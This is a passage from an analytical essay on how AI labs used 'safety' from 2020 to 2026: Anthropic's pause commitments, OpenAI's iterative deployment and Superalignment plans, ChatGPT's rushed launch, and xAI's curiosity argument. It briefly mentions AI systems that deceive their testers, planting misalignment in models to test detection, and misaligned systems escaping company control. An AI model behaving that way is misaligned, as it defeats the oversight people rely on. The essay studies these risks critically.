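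These accounts can all be true, but they point to different dangers. If OpenAI was neglecting the research that would give models good values, the danger was misalignment. If its leaders were insincere, even a perfectly aligned AI would have been controlled by the wrong people, which is closer to the power sense of safety. Sutskever and Brockman had raised a similar doubt in 2017, when they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

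In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained Anthropic's founding without mentioning OpenAI. He wrote that a company could reduce the risk "for everyone in the industry" by building AI carefully, because other companies would copy what it did. That may have been his plan in 2020, but he was writing six years later, and Anthropic's first public statement contains nothing like it.

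### From reliable systems to catastrophe

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). It said it would use the money to develop large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust", meaning that people could direct them, understand how they worked and rely on them in unfamiliar conditions. It promised research into "increasing the safety of AI systems", by which it meant making large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and using more human feedback.

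The announcement presents safety as good engineering, much like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which it lists among the team's earlier work. It doesn't mention catastrophe, superintelligence or rival labs. Tech Brew guessed that the founders were worried about the biases GPT-3 had picked up from the internet, a reasonable reading of what they had published. When Anthropic raised another $580 million, it still described its aim as improving the "safety properties" of large models.

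Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March 2023, was much franker. The company now wrote that AI systems might "strategically pursue dangerous goals" and that the results could be catastrophic. Its case for building such systems anyway runs as follows:

1. **Powerful AI may come soon.** The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, so it doubled about every three and a half months. More computing power had predictably made models better. AI might therefore equal people at most intellectual tasks within a decade.
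2. **Nobody knows how to make it safe.** A chess grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. People would be the novices in judging a system more competent than they are.
3. **Competition makes this worse.** Companies or countries in a race might deploy systems they have no good reason to trust.
4. **The necessary research requires frontier models.** Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
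5. **A lab that puts safety first must therefore work with frontier models.** Anthropic called this "a major reason" that it existed.

The forecast has held up well. The fourth step is weaker, because researchers can learn a good deal from small models. Anthropic reported that its attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks had succeeded on small language models, and it planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to be dangerous. It argued only that such work could not replace research on frontier models. Legg had made the same chicken-and-egg argument, but by 2023 there were systems to experiment on.

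This step fits awkwardly with Amodei's later remark, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that slowing down in 2023 to work on the alignment of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If he was right, having frontier models in 2023 helped alignment research mainly by keeping Anthropic in a position to have the next ones.

The fifth step also doesn't explain why the research needed a new company. The founders already had access to frontier models at OpenAI, where they had trained one. Their argument justifies a new company only if OpenAI and DeepMind would not do the research properly, and the post does not discuss either lab's record.

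### Where falling behind becomes a danger

For most of the post, Anthropic uses "safety" in the misalignment sense and treats the frontier model as something to study. The meaning shifts when the company weighs what it calls "a difficult trade-off". It first promises to make every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In the next sentence it warns against "excessive caution" that would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier", and from there on it treats falling behind as a danger in itself.

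This is a mild form of the race sense. Anthropic claimed only that it had to stay near the front, not that it had to win. OpenAI had made a similar claim in its Charter, though its reason was influence and Anthropic's was research. Because the frontier keeps moving, a lab that wants to stay near it has to spend far more on each new model, so it needs investors and customers, who would like it to move faster. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complained that the post didn't discuss anybody's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". He was right that the post left this out, and Anthropic described the balance it had to strike without giving a rule for when safety should take priority.

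Anthropic did describe when AI development should stop. In what it called a pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to gather the evidence, "sound the alarm" and help to halt development. It admitted that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. A company could therefore follow this plan in good faith and learn too late that it should have stopped.

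### Holding back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. *Core views on AI safety* explained that Anthropic generally kept its capabilities research private because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". By March 2023 the company had begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller.

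Anthropic withheld Claude because releasing it might lead other developers to race faster, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of what users might do with it. In this case, the race sense of safety was a reason to hold back. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's founders meant what they wrote about acceleration, since they probably gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, though a company barely a year old may also have had practical reasons to wait.

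Anthropic's explanation for releasing Claude resembles OpenAI's for releasing the full GPT-2. Both companies compared their model with what the public already had and concluded that one more release would change little. This reasoning restrains a lab only while it is ahead, and a rival can end the restraint at any time by releasing a comparable model.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude may not have slowed anyone down, either. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had pushed ahead with ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

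### Race to the top

Matuschak had also asked how Anthropic's work would affect other labs. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", competition in which labs copy one another's safety practices. He gave the fullest account in the second of his 2026 essays. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and published analyses of risk help the public judge the whole industry. The most concrete mechanism is recruitment. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

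He added that this does not mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one, explicitly rejecting the race sense of "safety". But a few paragraphs later he wrote that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he accepts a race between countries but not one between companies.

Leading by example is also hard to separate from trying to win. Amodei called it "a real tension" that the race to the top works better for the leading company, while "being ahead also accelerates the field". A lab that wants its example to count therefore has much the same reason to compete as a lab that wants to win. He noted that setting an example still works to some extent from behind. That would allow the more modest strategy of staying slightly behind the leader, roughly as Anthropic did when it held back Claude.

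### A promise to stop

The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was Anthropic's most important attempt to start a race to the top. It committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards once its models reached certain capabilities. If a model could help someone create biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to strengthen its safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, because nobody yet knew what such models would require.

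The policy also "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. People treated this requirement as central to the policy even though it was only implicit. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the later rewrite, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The commenter had been asking about a different promise, not to push AI capabilities forward, which many of the employees denied Anthropic had ever made.

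| Version | In force from | What it meant for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the commitment, makes testing rules looser, and adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Keeps the commitment, but no longer requires level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
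| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause whatever rivals do |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold to cases where progress could keep accelerating |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy nine months later, and Firstpost reported that Anthropic said it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

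In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Some safeguards it expected to need at higher levels also looked impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, and it deserves some credit for openly dropping the promise instead.

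The most important change was to the promise's purpose. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever others did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaces this with a concern for the total risk from all developers. The company argued that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this argument, stopping while others continue is itself unsafe, so the race sense of safety overrides the others.

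The argument is respectable, but any lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and nearly all of them do. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it.

Anthropic kept some narrower promises. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commitment applies Bostrom's point about long leads. Anthropic will also delay such a model if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

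In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was ahead, and Anthropic promised to slow down when it was far ahead itself. Neither promised to stop in the situation Brockman had feared in 2018, a close race against careless rivals, where stopping would be hardest and probably most valuable.

### The threshold arrives

The threshold for AI research became important sooner than most people expected. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic defined it partly as a doubling of the rate of progress, or two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year's work makes AI nine times more powerful by some measure, a year at double speed makes it 81 times more powerful, not 18. In a new version in July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research but the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing.

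*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The filing was evidence against the suspicion that the company was rewording the threshold to avoid reaching it. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold on its own, "though this assessment is uncertain".

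On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American frontier labs were "rarely more than a few months apart". If they are that close, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, so its policy probably did not require the delay. Anthropic chose to slow down alone nine months after arguing that doing so might make the world less safe. Six weeks is much shorter than an indefinite pause, but the delay suggests that a leading lab has more room to wait than that argument implied.

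### One more competitor

In OpenAI's first years, critics argued that having a rival close behind made DeepMind more dangerous. The same objection applies to Anthropic, perhaps more strongly, since it was at least the third lab to enter the race on grounds of safety. Each newcomer hires more researchers, attracts more investment and gives the others less time. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing towards superintelligence in order to pursue Amodei's "race to the top", Anthropic pushes other labs to join both races. That might be worthwhile if the top were safe enough, but Mowshowitz considers it "woefully inadequate".

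Some made-up numbers help show what the disagreement is about. Suppose two labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 19%. Then a third lab arrives with only a 2% chance of causing one.

| Effect of the new lab on the other two | Their risk each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 21% |
| They copy its safety practices | 9% | 19% |
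| They hurry to stay ahead of it | 12% | 24% |

A very careful new lab only has to make its rivals slightly safer to offset the risk it adds, but it does harm if it makes them rush slightly. A new lab that is no more careful than its rivals has to cut their risk roughly in half to offset its own. The case for Anthropic therefore depends more on how it affects OpenAI, Google and other labs than on how careful it is itself.

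Anthropic has good evidence that others copied it. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic also points out that some companies adopted filters like its own for questions about biological weapons, and that laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic is judging its own influence, and governments might have acted anyway, but the order of events supports its claim.

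The practices that spread most easily were documents and filters, which require fairly little sacrifice from a successful company. Stopping development requires much more, and even Anthropic dropped its promise to do so. Other labs can also follow Anthropic in abandoning commitments. Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

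Anthropic's effect on the pace of the field is harder to measure, because nobody can say how fast the other labs would have moved without it. Amodei concedes that a leading lab speeds up the field, and The Atlantic's report suggests that Anthropic hurried OpenAI before releasing anything itself. But Anthropic kept its capabilities research private, and its founders would probably have gone on building large models at OpenAI if they had stayed.

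Amodei's best reply, made in September 2026, is that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the models of the day. An extra year or two with the models of 2026, he wrote, could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, speeding up the early years did little damage, provided that labs slow down later. But some preparation takes time however capable the models are. Laboratory trials take months, and Anthropic itself complained in February 2026 that government action on safety had moved slowly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would make the years before 2023 valuable too.

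Anthropic has probably made the other labs somewhat more careful and somewhat faster, and I doubt that the added care has made up for the added speed. Its position has changed since 2022, when it held back Claude because it worried that a release would make other labs go faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" while its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. This time it was worried that its own safeguards could not keep up.

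## 2020 to 2024: Product release as a safety method

In June 2020, OpenAI released its first commercial product, an interface (API) that gave customers access to GPT-3. The model stayed on OpenAI's own computers, and customers' programs sent it text and got text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access rather than publishing the model as it had eventually published GPT-2. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Small businesses would be able to use a model that only larger companies could afford to run. OpenAI would also find it easier to respond to misuse.

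Safety was the last reason OpenAI gave for offering its model through an interface, but it was a good one, because the company could cut off a spammer. OpenAI started with a small group of customers, reviewed each application before it launched, and was especially wary of any that turned arbitrary prompts into large amounts of text. It wrote that because a model's uses are hard to predict, "it feels inherently safer" to widen access over time than to publish a model and lose control of it.

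This compares selling access with publishing the model, but OpenAI could also have done neither. Seven months earlier, in their last report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues had called an easy-to-use public text generator "a substantial threat". OpenAI's checks on customers partly addressed that warning. By March 2022, the company had dropped its waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect misuse.

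By citing small businesses, OpenAI appealed to safety in the sense of preventing concentrated power, since it was promising to spread the technology beyond a few large companies. But those businesses could do only what OpenAI allowed, and OpenAI could change the terms. Sutskever had proposed roughly this arrangement in 2016: sharing the benefits of AI while keeping the science private.

In 2020, OpenAI listed money first among its reasons for releasing GPT-3 as a product. It later emphasized the problem of release. In comments to a US government agency about open model weights, OpenAI wrote that after GPT-2 it "again faced the question of how to release" GPT-3, and that it responded with its first product.

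### What the customers did

After nearly two years of selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI argued that it had learned things it could not have learned in a laboratory. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but it also found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

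As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because propagandists were known to write long misleading articles by hand. But in a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater risk.

These findings are evidence that a lab can't foresee every harm, but they all concern harms that a company can notice and correct. When someone uses a model to sell fake medicine, OpenAI can close the account and write a better rule. Those steps would come too late if a customer had already used a model to make a pathogen, or if a misaligned system had already escaped the company's control.

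OpenAI also found that safety work could make its products more attractive to customers. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, began as research into long-term alignment, and developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3. To reduce spam, OpenAI had limited how fast customers could use the system, and these limits also helped customers control their spending. The company conceded that safety and profit would not always coincide, since more powerful systems would often take longer to test.

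InstructGPT also brought vocabulary from the misalignment sense of "safety" into product development. An "aligned" model was now one that stayed on task and gave customers what they meant to ask for. That is part of what superintelligence researchers want, and it is much easier to achieve than the rest because customers can usually tell whether an answer is good.

### The argument for releasing early

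By 2023 OpenAI had a general theory of why it should release its systems. It called this iterative deployment, and Altman set it out that February in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company would release successively more powerful systems and learn from each, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right" when AGI arrived. In April, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) applied the theory to OpenAI's products. It covers children, privacy, factual errors and abuse, and doesn't mention superintelligence.

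The theory assumes, in part, that laboratory testing will miss some harms. This is easy to test by comparing what a company predicted before a launch with what happened afterwards, and the experience with GPT-3 supports it. But the assumption doesn't establish how many people need access. A lab can learn a lot from a few hundred outside testers, so the case for a mass launch depends on how much more it would learn from millions of users.

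Another premise is that society needs time to adapt. Researchers can test parts of this too, for instance by checking whether schools change their exams or legislatures pass laws before the next model arrives. If the premise is true, it supports waiting between releases at least as much as it supports making them.

One premise was that AGI should arrive soon and then improve slowly. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought this combination of short timelines and a slow takeoff was "the safest quadrant", partly because they feared a compute overhang, a stock of computer hardware that a new AI method could suddenly exploit. If everyone stopped work on AI for ten years while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, whoever then discovered how to build AGI could buy 32 times as much computing power for the same money. The system could then improve abruptly. If labs instead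 build AI as early as they can, the limited supply of hardware slows them down and progress is more gradual.

Nobody can test this claim properly before AGI exists, because it is about how AGI would develop under two different histories. It also fits badly with Altman's later efforts to raise money for manufacturing AI chips. Someone who fears a surplus of hardware has a reason not to make more, unless he expects to use the chips as fast as factories can make them.

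Altman also argued that an early AGI would make coordination easier. Fewer labs can build frontier models now than might be able to in twenty years, and a handful of companies can agree to slow down more easily than fifty can. The argument holds only if the early releases don't create new competitors.

In the same essay he wrote that OpenAI had been "wrong in our original thinking about openness" and had moved from wanting to release everything to wanting to share access and benefits safely. The founders had privately planned limits on openness from the start, so the change was less of a discovery than his account suggests.

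### How one release can undo the argument

Scott Alexander, who had attacked OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015, replied to Altman in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared Altman's essay to a hypothetical ExxonMobil statement on climate change, excellent in itself, that promises to do everything right once the climate becomes a real threat. He mainly objected that OpenAI didn't follow its own theory of gradual adaptation. Under that theory, a company would release a system, then wait until society had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4.

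Alexander also considered how much time for alignment research the releases had taken away. The forecast date for superintelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved from 2043 to 2031. He thought that was something of an overreaction, but on those dates the time left for the research had shrunk from twenty years to eight. Researchers would have to work two and a half times as fast to make up the loss. Better models to study might speed them up somewhat, but those he had spoken to said existing models already gave them as much work as they could handle.

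Alexander tried to make a better argument for OpenAI. Careful developers with a two-year lead over careless ones could use it up only once, he reasoned, and the extra two years would be worth more just before AI becomes dangerous than in 2023, so they should keep going at full speed for now. Amodei made much the same argument in 2026. But Alexander objected that the leads kept disappearing. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and the same happened with its image generator.

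Competition also undermines iterative deployment, which requires enough time between releases to see what goes wrong and fix it. If each release prompts competitors to hurry, that time shrinks, a company learns less from each system before it has to launch the next, and the method loses its value as the systems become more dangerous.

OpenAI accepted part of this, writing that it would significantly change its plans if releases began "accelerating an unsafe race" or doing other harm that outweighed their benefits. It didn't say how it would recognise such a race, and the race that best fit this description had begun almost three months before Altman published the essay.

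### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview. According to reporting in The Atlantic, excerpted by Willison (2023), the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it. Those who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

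The launch of ChatGPT is good evidence for the first premise of iterative deployment, because OpenAI could not predict even how many people would use it, but it does little to show that the company controlled the process. In April 2023 OpenAI wrote that it released systems "cautiously and gradually", to "a steadily broadening group of people". It had begun releasing the GPT-3 interface that way, but ChatGPT reached at least ten times as many people as anyone in the betting pool had expected.

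The timing also left OpenAI little room to apply lessons from ChatGPT to GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between training and release. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so its main training must have finished by mid-September 2022, about two and a half months before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI could still use what it learned from ChatGPT to adjust GPT-4's behaviour and safeguards. The delay counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company interested only in speed would have released the stronger model sooner.

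According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, as summarised in a *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic did have a chatbot but was holding it back for fear of making other labs race. If Mallaby is right, a rumour was enough to prompt OpenAI's release despite Anthropic's restraint, so one lab's restraint does little good unless its rivals can verify it.

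A safety method should have some influence on when a launch happens, but in Mallaby's account OpenAI timed the launch in response to a competitor. People at OpenAI may still have believed in learning from release. The company had been making that argument since 2020, and a lab can hurry to do something it already thinks is right.

OpenAI can fairly argue that several companies had similar models by then, so someone would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or so. The public and governments began to take AI much more seriously once people could try it, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the *Statement on AI Risk* six months after ChatGPT's launch. This supports the premise that release gives society time to adapt, provided that the warning was worth more than the months lost by releasing early.

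Before ChatGPT's launch, AI companies had generally been cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby argues that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months after the launch, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

### Google DeepMind and "responsibly"

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented the merger as a way to build more capable AI more safely and responsibly. This was in one respect a gain for safety, because DeepMind's motto from 2014, "Solve Intelligence", did not mention danger.

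"Responsibly" is a weaker word than "safely" because it describes how a company behaves rather than the machine or its effects. A company can behave responsibly by any ordinary standard and still build something it can't control. The word also suits a business with billions of users, because it covers privacy, bias and misinformation as easily as extinction. A promise to be responsible lets the company decide who would control AGI, which the agreement DeepMind's founders made with Google before the sale had at least specified.

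Here "safety" mostly refers to product release. But the lab's leaders still worried about misalignment. Hassabis and Legg both signed the statement on extinction risk from AI the month after DeepMind merged with Google Brain.

### A team for the other problem

OpenAI's products had made its safety work more practical, but in July 2023 the company also created a team to work on the older fear of losing control of superintelligent AI. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Its job was to work out how to make AI systems follow human intent even when they are much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade, and that it had no solution for controlling one.

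OpenAI made InstructGPT and ChatGPT useful by having people judge the models' answers and training the models to produce the kind of answers people preferred. This method stops working when a model understands the subject better than the people judging it, because they may reward an answer that only looks right. OpenAI wrote that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the rest of the work. To trust such a researcher, the team first had to do three things:

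1. Train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging, and study whether good behaviour carries over to tasks nobody can check.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and see whether the tests catch them.

The third step is a sensible check on the second, since a test that misses a planted fault offers little reassurance about an unplanted one. But a deliberately misaligned model may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident. The plan also needs an AI that can do alignment research and whose results people can trust, and building one is a good part of the original problem.

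OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems in four years. In a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years.

The commitment was large, but it was less than a fifth of the company's computers, because the amount was fixed in July 2023 and OpenAI kept buying more. If OpenAI's supply doubled every year, the promised amount would be 1.25% of the total by the four-year deadline. OpenAI also called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have argued that some of the promised computing power was for those teams.

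OpenAI's announcement separated the new team's work from the company's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. This let researchers work on a long-term problem without spending their days on product launches. But Sutskever and Leike's team, unlike the product teams, brought in no money, and a company could neglect one kind of safety and still report progress on "safety" by doing well at the other.

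OpenAI also did not say what it would do if the team failed, only that it hoped the findings would let the company and other researchers "plan appropriately". Four months earlier, Anthropic had written that if alignment proved impossible, its job would be to help stop development.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In its public explanation the board wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and did not mention safety. He returned within days, after protests from staff and pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

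Many people assumed that OpenAI's board had really fired Altman over safety. Willison thought The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported the theory that the crisis came from deep disagreements between those who wanted to sell products quickly and those who wanted to move cautiously. Some directors did hold strong views about safety. Sutskever ran Superalignment while on the board. Helen Toner, another director, had recently co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back Claude and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Altman was reportedly unhappy with the paper.

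Toner criticized the release for its effect on other companies, which OpenAI had itself named as a possible reason to change course. She was a director, but her opinion of the launch doesn't prove why the board acted a year later. The board said it had lost trust in what Altman told it, and that may have been its real reason.

Candour and safety are hard to separate, because iterative deployment depends on somebody being able to refuse a release, and that person has to know what the tests found and whether anyone ran them. In May 2026 a court hearing Musk's lawsuit saw a video deposition by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023 and briefly replaced Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its planned review by an internal safety board. She said under oath that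 he had not been telling the truth.

Lawyers also asked Murati whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, and she said, "Not always." She now runs a competing AI company, and her testimony is about what Altman told her, which doesn't establish that the model was released without a review. But she was the executive in charge of the technology, and she was testifying under penalty of perjury. If she is right, Altman misrepresented one of the checks that were supposed to make product releases safe.

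### "Shiny products"

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team. It moved the remaining members into other research groups, according to Morris (2024). The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years.

Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute".

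Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the computing power it was promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. These sources were anonymous and may have shared Leike's grievances, but their account matches what he had said under his own name. The ambiguities in the original promise do little to excuse OpenAI, because a team that was its chief bet should not have had to struggle for a share of computing power the company already had.

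Altman and Brockman replied the day after Leike's posts. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Since nobody could imagine every future scenario, they wrote, OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing", strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) noted that they gave few specifics about how the company put safety first in its current work. Altman was more conciliatory in his own post, agreeing with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" (reproduced in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*).

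The phrase "tight feedback loop" in Altman and Brockman's reply came from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where Altman had used it to explain why OpenAI should release its systems and learn from them. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* interpreted the reply to mean that the best way to test safety is on a real product, rather than by trying to anticipate a hypothetical superintelligence. On that view, the "shiny products" Leike had criticized were part of the safety work. But Leike's job had been to work on systems that might deceive the people testing them, and feedback from today's customers is a poor guide to how such systems would behave.

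OpenAI later stated its view more plainly in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where the wording of its case for release differed considerably from that of 2020. It defined safety as "enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", so a product's usefulness now counted towards safety as well as its harmlessness. The company explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems.

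| Date | OpenAI's words | The alternative to release it had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | "inherently safer to release them via an API" | Publishing the model for anyone to copy |
| February 2023 | "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" | Developing AGI in private and releasing it all at once |
| April 2023 | "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" | Relying on tests before release |
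| Later statement | "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" | Holding a system back |

Between 2020 and the last of these statements, OpenAI went from trying to release a product safely to treating product releases as a way to make AI safe. The company acknowledged that this approach depends on how AI develops. It called ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" because people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn, while people who expected a sudden leap saw a setback. It also said that some future models might be too risky for general release, and that it might restrict them to trusted users.

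OpenAI later described its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of the old thinking, in which a lab treats a weak system with "outsized caution". According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed and argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. The record from 2019 supports him. The main difference from OpenAI's later approach is that in 2019 the company was willing to delay its own product.

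Lawfare concluded from the end of the Superalignment team that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. A milder explanation is that OpenAI's leaders had come to believe researchers would learn more about alignment by working alongside the people who build the models. That would explain why the company moved the team's members into other groups, but not why it refused them processors while the team still existed.

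## 2023 to 2025: New labs and new rivals

When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, he thought the company was bound to lose to Google. By February 2023 it was winning, and he complained, in a remark quoted by TheBlaze, that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". That complaint was about safety in the sense of who holds power over AI. But when he announced a rival lab two months later, he said people could trust it for a different reason, which was that its AI would not want to kill anyone.

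### A machine that finds people interesting

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe. He said this "might be the best path to safety", because such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are "an interesting part of the universe". According to The Decoder (2023), he compared this with how humans respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them.

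He launched the company, xAI, in July. In an online talk that month, which Dezeen quoted, he called this approach "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety. The argument has three steps:

1. A lab can train an AI to care above all about understanding the universe.
2. That AI will find a world with people in it more interesting than a world without them. Musk's example was Mars, which he called fascinating but much less interesting than humanity, according to xAI's own summary in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*.
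3. An AI will not destroy what it finds interesting.

Musk preferred this to programming morality into a machine, which he feared would have unintended consequences. His concern was reasonable, since written rules tend to fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. An AI that tries hard to be accurate should also be easier to supervise than one that tells people what they want to hear.

But it is possible to be curious about something without wanting it to do well. Dazed (2023) pointed out that humanity is very curious about the natural world and has still destroyed rainforests and wiped out species. Scientists have kept chimpanzees in laboratory cages out of curiosity. A curious superintelligence might keep a few thousand people for study, or start a war to see what happens.

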